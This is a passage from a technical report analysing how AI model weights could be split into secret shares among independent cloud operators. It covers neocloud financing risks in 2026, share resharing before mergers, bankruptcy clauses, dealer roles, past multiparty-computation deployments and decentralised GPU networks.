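Nine of the thirteen candidates for one copy are neoclouds. If 80% of the neoclouds lost their independence, one or two would remain alongside Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The count would fall from seven to between four and six, depending on which neoclouds survived. Four would be just enough for the three-server design with a spare.

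An individual owner might have to replace an operator long before 2030. Suppose that each neocloud has an 80% chance of losing its independence over four years, at a steady rate. That works out at 33% a year. Assuming that hyperscalers survive and that neoclouds fail independently, the chance that the owner needs no replacement is:

| Operators | After one year | After two years | After four years |
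|---|---|---|---|
| Three neoclouds | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Two neoclouds, one hyperscaler | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| One neocloud, two hyperscalers | 67% | 45% | 20% |

Large neoclouds are probably safer than this average. But they aren't likely to fail independently, because they borrow from the same investors.

### The financing squeeze of autumn 2026

In June 2026 lenders were still easing their terms. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November.

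Investors sold AI shares around the world in the second week of October. Firmus began marketing its stock-market listing that week and gave up within three days. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 25% in the five trading days to 16 October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*, 2026). Three days later Microsoft cancelled a data-centre deal in Britain, which cast doubt on Nscale's plans to list. The South Korean neocloud Elice then fell 32% on its first day of trading, even though investors had asked for almost 400 times as many shares as it was selling. A portfolio manager quoted in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) said that such small, distant events wouldn't have meant much a few weeks earlier.

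One of CoreWeave's bonds, due in 2031, fell to about 79 cents on the dollar. A buyer at $79.25 would receive $9.75 a year and $100 at maturity, a return of about 16% a year. New lenders would want a similar rate for the same risk, though CoreWeave doesn't pay that rate on its existing debt. Its debt was $35 billion in June, when it had quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion and a net loss of $626 million. By November, the debt was $41.6 billion, according to *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026).

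CoreWeave's largest secured loan, for $8.5 billion, was still trading at around 99 cents on the dollar. Lenders with a claim on chips and customer contracts evidently expected to be repaid even if CoreWeave ran into trouble. So after a default, the machines might keep running under someone else's control.

Two of the small companies that matter most to the count are short of money. Second Order by TKN reports that Firmus had to prepay up to $550 million for chips by December. ChronoScale billed customers $41.5 million in the quarter to August for a service that cost it $45.6 million to provide.

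### Customers, rescuers and new companies

None of this was due to a lack of customers. Sirois reports that CoreWeave and Nebius both said in November that customers wanted more computing power than the companies could deliver. Dina reports that Jensen Huang called demand for neoclouds "off the charts" in October. Neoclouds fail when their payments to lenders, landlords and chip suppliers exceed their income, which can happen while every chip is in use.

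They can also raise money by selling shares or convertible bonds. CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible bonds in September at 2.875% interest, and Nebius sold $5.75 billion in August. Buyers accept low interest because they can exchange these bonds for shares if the company does well. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Burns that selling shares or convertible bonds is now the natural choice for CoreWeave. That would leave existing shareholders owning less of the company, but the company would survive.

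Nvidia has good reason to keep its customers in business. It guarantees some of their rent, holds $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips, and has talked to insurers about loans backed by those chips. *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, from the newsletter The Information, raises the question of how many young AI clouds Nvidia can support.

A rescue could save an operator while making it less independent. Nvidia was discussing an investment in Firmus that is below the middle test's $1 billion limit. If it grew past that limit, Firmus would be tied through Nvidia to CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Lambda. The count for one copy would stay at seven, because Microsoft could still take the place of its suppliers. But Anthropic and OpenAI might want to avoid Microsoft as well as Amazon and Google. In that case they would still have five operators, but the fifth would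 have to be Nscale, most of whose contracted capacity isn't running yet.

New companies also keep entering the market. SemiAnalysis was tracking 114 more GPU clouds in September 2026 than ten months earlier. *QumulusAI's direct listing* (Kerravala, 2026) describes the July stock market listing of QumulusAI, which puts its own chips in other companies' buildings. QumulusAI billed $6.7 million in the June quarter, which at $5 per chip-hour is the income from about 600 chips. If those chips are recent, the company could run one copy of a trillion-parameter model and might become an eighth unaffiliated operator, though it is far too small to offer a public service.

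### Mergers so far

The wave of mergers that Gartner predicts had hardly begun by late 2026. Neoclouds have mostly bought software companies. Nscale agreed to pay about $1.65 billion for Anyscale, which makes software for spreading AI work across many machines (Dina, 2026, *Nscale buys Anyscale for about $1.65bn to move up the AI stack*). Prime Intellect, a smaller neocloud, bought a startup that speeds up inference (Palazzolo, *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*), and neither deal reduced the number of operators.

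Lightning AI and Voltage Park, two GPU clouds, merged in January 2026. Lightning had been reselling Amazon's chips, so the merger may not have reduced the number of separate fleets. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, one of its main landlords, for about $9 billion in shares. The deal would have given CoreWeave physical control of buildings where other companies might keep machines, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected it that October.

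None of the thirteen candidates is known to have bought another.

### Moving the shares to new operators

If two operators plan to merge, the owner can move the weights to a new group of operators. The owner could make new shares from its own copy, or the current operators could make them without anyone reassembling the weights. Cryptographers call the second method proactive resharing when the operators do it on a schedule or before a known problem, rather than after a theft.

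Suppose that A and B hold 614 and 423, the two shares of 37, and the owner wants C, D and E to take over:

1. A splits its share into three random pieces that add up to 614, and B does the same with 423.
2. Each sends one piece to C, one to D and one to E over encrypted connections.
3. C, D and E each add the two pieces they receive, which gives them their new shares.
4. The owner checks that the new group's answers match those of the original model.
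5. A and B erase their old shares, the pieces and all backups.

| | Piece from A | Piece from B | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 205 | 390 | 595 |
| D | 871 | 127 | 998 |
| E | 538 | 906 | 444 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | 614 | 423 | 37 |

For a trillion-parameter model in the three-server design, the operators would have to send about 144 TB in total, which would take a little over three hours at 100 gigabits per second. Finding a new operator with a free rack would take much longer.

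The weak point is step 5. If A and B both keep copies of their old shares, 614 and 423 still add up to 37, and C, D and E can't prevent that. If only A keeps a copy, the weights are safe, because 614 can't be combined with the new shares. In general, the old shares are harmless as long as no more than *t* of the old operators keep them. With three old operators and *t* = 1, at least two have to erase their shares.

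A merger makes it harder to ensure that shares are erased, because the two companies that most need to erase theirs will soon have the same management. The model's owner should therefore move the shares before the merger takes effect, while each company still has its own managers and lawyers. Even then, an auditor can watch engineers wipe a disk but can't prove that nobody made another copy.

Refreshing the shares regularly reduces the risk. If the operators replace their shares every month, two merging companies can rebuild the weights only from shares from the same month. Companies that erased their earlier shares have only the current ones to deal with when they announce the merger.

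### Contracts and bankruptcy

The owner's contracts can give it time to move a share when an operator is being sold. Many commercial contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets a customer leave if someone buys the supplier. A clause for weight shares should require notice when the companies sign a deal, let the owner move the share before the deal closes, and require the operator to help with the move and erase what it holds. It should also apply when an operator that holds another share buys a minority stake, perhaps 10%, and when lenders take over a subsidiary. CoreWeave keeps many of its chips in such subsidiaries, so a clause that covered only the parent company could miss a change in who controls the machines. A neocloud with other customers waiting may refuse these terms if the owner is renting only one rack.

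Bankruptcy can weaken these rights. American law generally overrides a clause that ends a contract because the other side has gone bankrupt, and customers may need a court's permission to take back property. A short contract that expires unless both sides renew it would be safer for the owner than a long one with a right to cancel.

An administrator, or a lender that takes over a subsidiary, could get the machines and any share still stored on them. The administrator's job is to raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder for a failed neocloud's racks may well be another cloud company that already holds a share. The sale would then give that company a second share. The owner of the weights should ask the administrator to wipe the disks before any sale. The administrator would have little reason to refuse, because wiping costs little and doesn't make the chips less valuable.

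The owner can also encrypt the stored share and supply the key only when the machines start. A lender that seized a switched-off rack would then get only encrypted data, but an administrator who kept the rack running would have the share in the rack's memory. That could last more than a year, since Core Scientific ran its data centres throughout a bankruptcy from December 2022 to January 2024. Meanwhile, security staff may leave a failing company, and those who stay may be easier to bribe.

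Moving a company's share of the weights when its bonds collapse would be safer than waiting until it files for bankruptcy. CoreWeave's bonds gave that kind of warning in October, which may turn out to be a false alarm. An owner can act on such warnings only if a spare operator has a free rack within about 50 km.

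## Ways to enlarge the pool of operators

The pool has seven unaffiliated operators for one copy of a trillion-parameter model and four for a public service. To improve on these numbers, an owner can change the protocol so that it needs fewer large outside companies, or look for machines beyond the usual clouds.

### The owner as a share holder

The owner can hold a share itself. In a two-server protocol, it could keep 614 and give 423 to an outside host. The host can't rebuild the weight from its share alone, and the owner already knows that the weight is 37. The owner no longer needs the non-collusion assumption, so it doesn't have to check the host's ties to other companies. Any of the thirteen candidates for one copy could serve as the host.

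The owner can also act as the dealer, so fast two-server systems such as Sigma and FuseFSS need no third organisation. The host could still cheat during the calculation, so the protocol would need check values. A thief could steal the complete weights from the owner, whether or not the owner outsources anything.

In other arrangements, the owner replaces only one outside organisation:

| Arrangement | Owner's role | Outside organisations | Who could still rebuild the weights |
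|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | One share, and dealer | 1 | No outsider |
| Two servers and a dealer | Dealer only | 2 | Both hosts together |
| Three servers, honest majority | One share | 2 | Both hosts together |
| Five servers, honest majority | One share | 4 | Any three hosts |

Hiding the weights under a random mask leaves the owner with as much work as the host. Suppose a weight is 37 and the owner adds a mask of 210, so the host holds 247. For an input of 5, the host returns 247 × 5, which is 235 modulo 1,000. The owner then subtracts 210 × 5, which is 50 modulo 1,000, to get the right answer, 185. This correction requires a multiplication of the same size as the one the owner outsourced. A random mask for a whole model has as many numbers as the model has weights, so removing it takes about as much arithmetic as running the model. A mask with a simple pattern would be quicker to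 remove but might also be easier to guess.

At a 73-fold slowdown, an owner would use 84,000 of its own chips for a public service that it could run alone on 1,200. Even one copy would take a full rack of 72 chips instead of two. An owner short of chips therefore gains nothing by holding a share.

A bank may refuse to send its documents to an AI lab, while the lab refuses to send its weights to the bank. If each holds a share of both the documents and the weights, neither sees the other's secret. For such customers, the owner counts as one more operator for a single copy, but it adds none for a public service.

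### A party that only prepares random material

In some three-party protocols, one party is a dealer, which takes no part once a user's input arrives. *High-Throughput Secure Multiparty Computation with an Honest Majority in Various Network Settings* (Harth-Kitzerow and Carle, 2022) compares several such protocols, including an older one called Astra. The table shows how a protocol of Astra's type multiplies the weight 37 by the input 5, modulo 1,000.

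| | Dealer | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Mask 210 | Masked weight 247, mask piece 900 | Masked weight 247, mask piece 310 |
| Input | Mask 444 | Masked input 449, mask piece 71 | Masked input 449, mask piece 373 |
| Product of the masks | 210 × 444 = 240 | Piece 655 | Piece 585 |
| Share of the answer | None | 18 | 167 |

The answer is (247 − 210) × (449 − 444), which expands into four terms. Both operators know 247 and 449, so B can multiply them without A's help. Each operator can work out its part of the two middle terms from its own mask pieces. Only the last term, 210 × 444, needs both complete masks, and the dealer supplies it. A and B end up with 18 and 167, which add up to the answer, 185.

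The dealer does one multiplication, A does two and B does three. The dealer also sends very little. The dealer and A can each generate 655 from a secret seed they share, so the dealer sends only 585, to B. When a layer adds up thousands of products, the dealer sums its own terms first and sends one number for the total.

The dealer doesn't always do the least work. In Harth-Kitzerow and Carle's protocol, the three parties do five multiplications in total instead of six, but the dealer does two of them and one of the operators does only one. This reduces the work of the operators, who have users waiting, rather than the dealer's.

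For one copy of a model shaped like Kimi K2, producing 10 tokens per second, the dealer's requirements are roughly these:

- **Arithmetic:** Each token uses 32 billion weights, and each 64-bit multiplication takes 36 small ones. That is only about 1% of an H100's rated speed.
- **Memory:** The dealer can prepare thousands of future tokens at a time, one layer after another. It then needs only one layer's masks in memory, about 130 GB, and can regenerate the rest from a seed.
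- **Network:** The dealer sends one of every three numbers that the parties exchange. If total traffic is similar to Sigma's, that is 1 GB per second.

The operators would have to let the dealer keep a separate stock of material for each expert, because nobody knows in advance which experts a token will use. Non-linear functions need more preparation. Even so, a server with eight chips would probably be enough, whereas an ordinary operator would need a full rack.

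Function secret sharing would make the dealer's job much harder, since the dealer would have to send 46 GB of FuseFSS keys per second for the same model. A large university with a 100-gigabit connection could send enough keys for fewer than three tokens per second. Preparing the keys in advance doesn't help much, because a day's supply would fill about 4,000 TB. The operators also need the keys in their chips' memory during use. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* reports that a single comparison key takes up more than a kilobyte, so even its small model would need over a terabyte of material for 100,000 inputs.

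The dealer can be anywhere, because only one pair of parties in Harth-Kitzerow and Carle's three-party protocol needs a low-latency connection. Firmus could prepare material in Australia for two operators in northern Virginia without building anything near them. Needing only two sites close together may be more useful than the smaller hardware requirement.

### Whether a university, foundation or auditor could be the dealer

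Universities already do similar work. World, a company that identifies people by their irises, splits its database of iris codes among several organisations. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the operators are the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a centre at UC Berkeley. The published three-party design gave each party eight H100s, about the size of server a dealer for one copy would need.

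Security is a bigger obstacle than hardware, because a thief who breaks into the dealer needs only one operator's data to get the weights. If each of the two operators has a 5% chance of a break-in and the dealer is a university with a 60% chance, the thief has a 6% chance of getting the weights, compared with 5% if a single host with the same security as an operator held them all. To act as dealer, a university would need a small, isolated site with its own security staff, which most computer science departments don't have.

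An auditor that held a share would have a conflict of interest if it also inspected the operators. A foundation might be a better choice, but it would need to hire people who can protect its share from foreign intelligence services.

An owner could also do without a dealer, but this would increase traffic. *FESC* (2026) estimates that, to run 128 tokens through a small 12-layer model, a dealer would send 0.92 GB of material, while two servers making the same material together would exchange about 8.4 GB. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) describes another option, in which sealed chips from different makers generate the material at each of the two servers. The owner then has to trust those chips, but only to prepare random numbers.

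For one copy of the model, adding the light role of dealer might bring in one to three organisations that couldn't run a full share. It adds none for a public service, where multiplying the masks alone would take about 3,000 H100s running at half their rated speed, and the dealer would have to send roughly 120 TB per second.

### How earlier systems found their operators

Light work does not seem to be enough to attract many operators, since even systems that collect statistics have few. Many of these systems use Prio, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2017. Each browser or phone splits a number, such as a count of errors, into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and only the totals are combined.

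**Firefox.** Mozilla first tried Prio in late 2018. Mozilla's *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019) explains that Mozilla was running both servers itself because it had no independent partner yet, so it limited the next test to 1% of users of an early test version of Firefox. In October 2023, Mozilla announced a partnership with Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). One share now goes to Divvi Up and the other to Mozilla. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service honestly and would refuse to cheat even if Mozilla asked.

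**Covid exposure notifications.** In 2020, phones that warned people about contact with an infected person also sent statistics to health authorities. A diagram by MITRE (2023), a nonprofit research company, shows servers at five organisations. Apple and Google collected encrypted shares of these statistics from phones, ISRG and the US National Institutes of Health each processed one set of shares, and MITRE combined the results.

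Only two organisations held readable shares, but all five had to work together. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, recalls that the five had no common release process or even a shared calendar system. A full test needed two phones and software from at least three organisations. Errors were hard to trace because a corrupted share looks like a valid one.

ISRG and its partners put the two processing servers on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's, and a mistake in any exchange could have left a security hole. If the servers had held weight shares, Amazon and Google would have been the operators, because they controlled the machines.

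**Advertising measurement.** In 2022, engineers discussed a system that would tell advertisers whether their ads worked without tracking individuals. It needed three "helper parties", which one participant described as distinct companies, at most one of which could be malicious (benjaminsavage, 2022). Taubeneck (2022) expected only a handful of such groups to emerge, probably made up of organisations like ISRG. Advertisers and publishers were unlikely to qualify, because some participants wanted to assume that they collude.

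Taubeneck (2022), in *What parties will participate in helper party networks?*, asked for more suggestions of who might participate. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, came up as a possibility. One participant found it hard to believe that public cloud providers would turn down the work.

Mozilla considered becoming a helper but wasn't inclined to. Thomson (2023) explained that browser makers should oversee the helpers, and that a company doing both jobs would have a conflict of interest. By September 2026, W3C's draft standard *Attribution Level 1* (2026) used a version of Prio that needs only two parties. Each browser maker would keep a list of services it trusts, but the draft doesn't specify how it would choose them.

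| System | Share holders | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox statistics | 2 | Mozilla and ISRG |
| Covid exposure statistics | 2 | ISRG and the National Institutes of Health |
| Advertising measurement | 3 proposed, later 2 | Not chosen in the draft |
| World's iris codes | 4 organisations | Nethermind and three universities |

ISRG holds a share in both of the first two systems and was an early suggestion for the third. When ISRG first offered its service, customers still had to find the second operator. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) call finding an independent party for the second server the "hardest barrier" to using this technology. Divvi Up has since processed more than 4.5 billion reports on ordinary cloud machines, so a shortage of hardware wasn't the problem.

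Having one nonprofit serve every customer makes recruitment easier but still gives each customer only one outside operator. A nonprofit can also have financial ties to other operators. ISRG acknowledged that Google and Facebook helped fund the development of Divvi Up. If Google held one weight share and ISRG another, the owner would want to know how much of ISRG's budget came from Google.

Unlike these projects, the owner of a frontier model could pay operators well. Companies have also agreed to do light work for other privacy systems. Dauterman and colleagues report that the telecom company PCCW, the Dutch research network SURF and the data-centre company Equinix agreed to run relays that hide who is looking up a web address. But a failed dealer could expose half of what a thief needs to steal a frontier model, while a failed relay operator exposes some browsing records. Lighter work therefore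 makes more organisations able to help, but doesn't make many more of them suitable.

Software can't solve this problem either. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) avoids recruiting operators by having each user's device set up the servers on several clouds. Across eight applications, this took about 5% longer than the usual arrangement and cost between 0.68 and 2.27 times as much. The method works because the secret belongs to the user. It wouldn't protect a model's weights, because a user who controlled the servers holding the shares could combine them.

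### Fleets outside Nvidia's financing

The next table applies the middle test to four kinds of fleet. The last column gives the estimated number of unaffiliated operators each kind adds for one copy. None of the four clearly adds an operator for a public service.

| Fleet | Size | Availability | Independence | Operators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Amazon's own chips | Ample | For rent, but in heavy demand | Both companies already count | 0 |
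| AMD clouds | Enough | For rent | Some ties to other candidates | 1 |
| Public supercomputers | Ample | Mostly for research | Government control | 0–2 |
| Telecom and national clouds | Probably enough | Varies | Mostly good, apart from buying Nvidia's chips | 3–6 |

**Google's and Amazon's chips** don't by themselves add companies to the list. Other companies could host Google's TPUs, and some already do, but a company whose leases Google guaranteed would depend on Google instead of Nvidia.

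**AMD clouds** add about one operator. The best candidate is TensorWave, which rents out AMD's chips. In 2025, AMD and Magnetar, a CoreWeave investor, led a $100 million funding round for TensorWave. That is well below the test's $1 billion limit, but if Magnetar owned at least 10% of both TensorWave and CoreWeave, the model's owner could use only one of them. Core42 has plenty of AMD chips in Buffalo, but Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in its parent company, G42, in 2024. That puts Core42 in the same group as Microsoft's suppliers, so it adds no operator.

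**Public supercomputers** are easily large enough to hold a copy of the model. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 AMD chips with 128 GB of memory each, and a copy needs about 160 of them. But laboratories normally award time on these machines to research projects, whose jobs run for hours, whereas an operator has to keep its share in memory and answer the other operators around the clock. A government project might get permission to do that, but a company selling a chatbot almost certainly wouldn't. An owner who fears the laboratory's government also gains little from using its computer.

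**Telecom and national clouds** are the most promising source of new operators. Nvidia lists Indosat in Indonesia, Naver in South Korea, YTL in Malaysia, Yotta in India, Claro in South America and Cassava in Africa among its cloud partners. They depend on Nvidia for chips and software, but none is known to have ties to it large enough to fail the middle test. Most have another business or a parent company to support them, so they may be less likely than a neocloud to run out of money. They also answer to different governments, which makes it harder for one court order to reach several shares.

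Their quality is less certain. SemiAnalysis couldn't test Indosat, Naver, the Canadian company Telus or Norway's Telenor for its 2025 ratings, though YTL is one of six companies with Nvidia's "Exemplar Cloud" label for reliable performance. Few of these companies publish how many chips they have free, so the estimate of three to six is a guess.

Distance rules out most combinations of these operators, but at least one location is good. Firmus, an Australian company, has machines in Singapore, and the Malaysian company YTL has its main data-centre park roughly 50 km away, across the border in Johor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have data centres in Singapore. An owner could therefore place shares with an Australian, a Malaysian and an American company, in two countries. The fibre route would probably be somewhat longer than 50 km, so users would wait a little longer for each token.

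### One protocol on different chips

An owner that keeps the shares on different makers' chips has to run one protocol on all of them. The arithmetic allows this because the protocol uses whole numbers modulo a fixed number, so each calculation has exactly one right answer, whereas ordinary AI calculations use fractions that two chips can round differently. Engineers can therefore check a new version of the software digit by digit.

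They would still have to write much of that software separately for each chip. Operators generate many of their masks from shared seeds, so every chip must turn the same seed into exactly the same numbers. The chips also differ in how quickly they multiply small whole numbers, and the group can compute only as fast as its slowest member.

Portable code can avoid the extra work, but it can be slow. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* reports that the whole calculation ran 2.9 to 4.3 times faster with a routine written specially for graphics chips than with one built from standard PyTorch operations. A version for Google's or Amazon's chips would need similar tuning.

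Even moving software between Nvidia chips can cause problems. When Ma and colleagues tried to compare FuseFSS with rival systems, one didn't run because its software didn't support their newer Nvidia chip. Another ran on ordinary processors, taking about 290 seconds for BERT, but crashed while preparing the program for the graphics chip. These are research prototypes, and a well-funded company could do better. AI now writes much of the code at leading labs, so the programming may soon be easy by comparison with the checking. The owner would still need experts to check each version, since a small error in how it handles masks could reveal the weights.

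### Decentralised GPU networks

Decentralised networks let many small owners rent out their graphics chips through a shared marketplace, often for cryptocurrency. With thousands of separate owners, these networks seem well suited to weight splitting, but SemiAnalysis rated four of them, Akash, Aethir, Salad and Clore, "Underperforming" in 2025. Vast.ai, another marketplace with many small hosts, earned Bronze.

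Some of the machines on these networks are in professional data centres, and others are home computers. A powerful gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so holding 20 TB takes 625 cards. Three operators of that size would need 1,875 cards. If each card works 99.9% of the time and there are no spares, all 1,875 are working at once only 15% of the time.

The delay between homes is an even bigger problem. If each round trip takes 30 milliseconds, the 5,700 rounds of messages needed for a single token take nearly three minutes, and a 500-token reply would take about a day. Adding machines doesn't shorten the delay.

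It is also hard to verify who owns the machines. One person can open hundreds of accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Sealed chips can prove that a machine is genuine, but not that two machines have different owners. A network can require a deposit for each machine, but this would deter ordinary fraudsters more than a state that wants a frontier model.

Suppose that the owner cuts the model into many slices, splits each slice into shares, and gives the shares to randomly chosen machines. An attacker who controls some of the machines would get roughly this much of the model:

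| Attacker's part of the network | Three holders per slice, any two can rebuild it | 21 holders per slice, any 11 can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | Almost nothing |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each operator has a 10% chance of being compromised, an owner who uses three large operators will probably lose nothing, while one who spreads thousands of slices across many operators will almost certainly lose about a tenth of the model. Using 21 holders helps a great deal against an attacker who controls 20% of the network, but it requires seven times as many machines and much more traffic. It doesn't help once the attacker controls half the network, and the owner cannot reliably tell when that happens.

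These networks therefore add no operators for a frontier model at present, but they could help an owner find a data-centre company with a few hundred good chips to rent. The owner would do better to contract with that company directly, after finding out who owns it and where its machines are.
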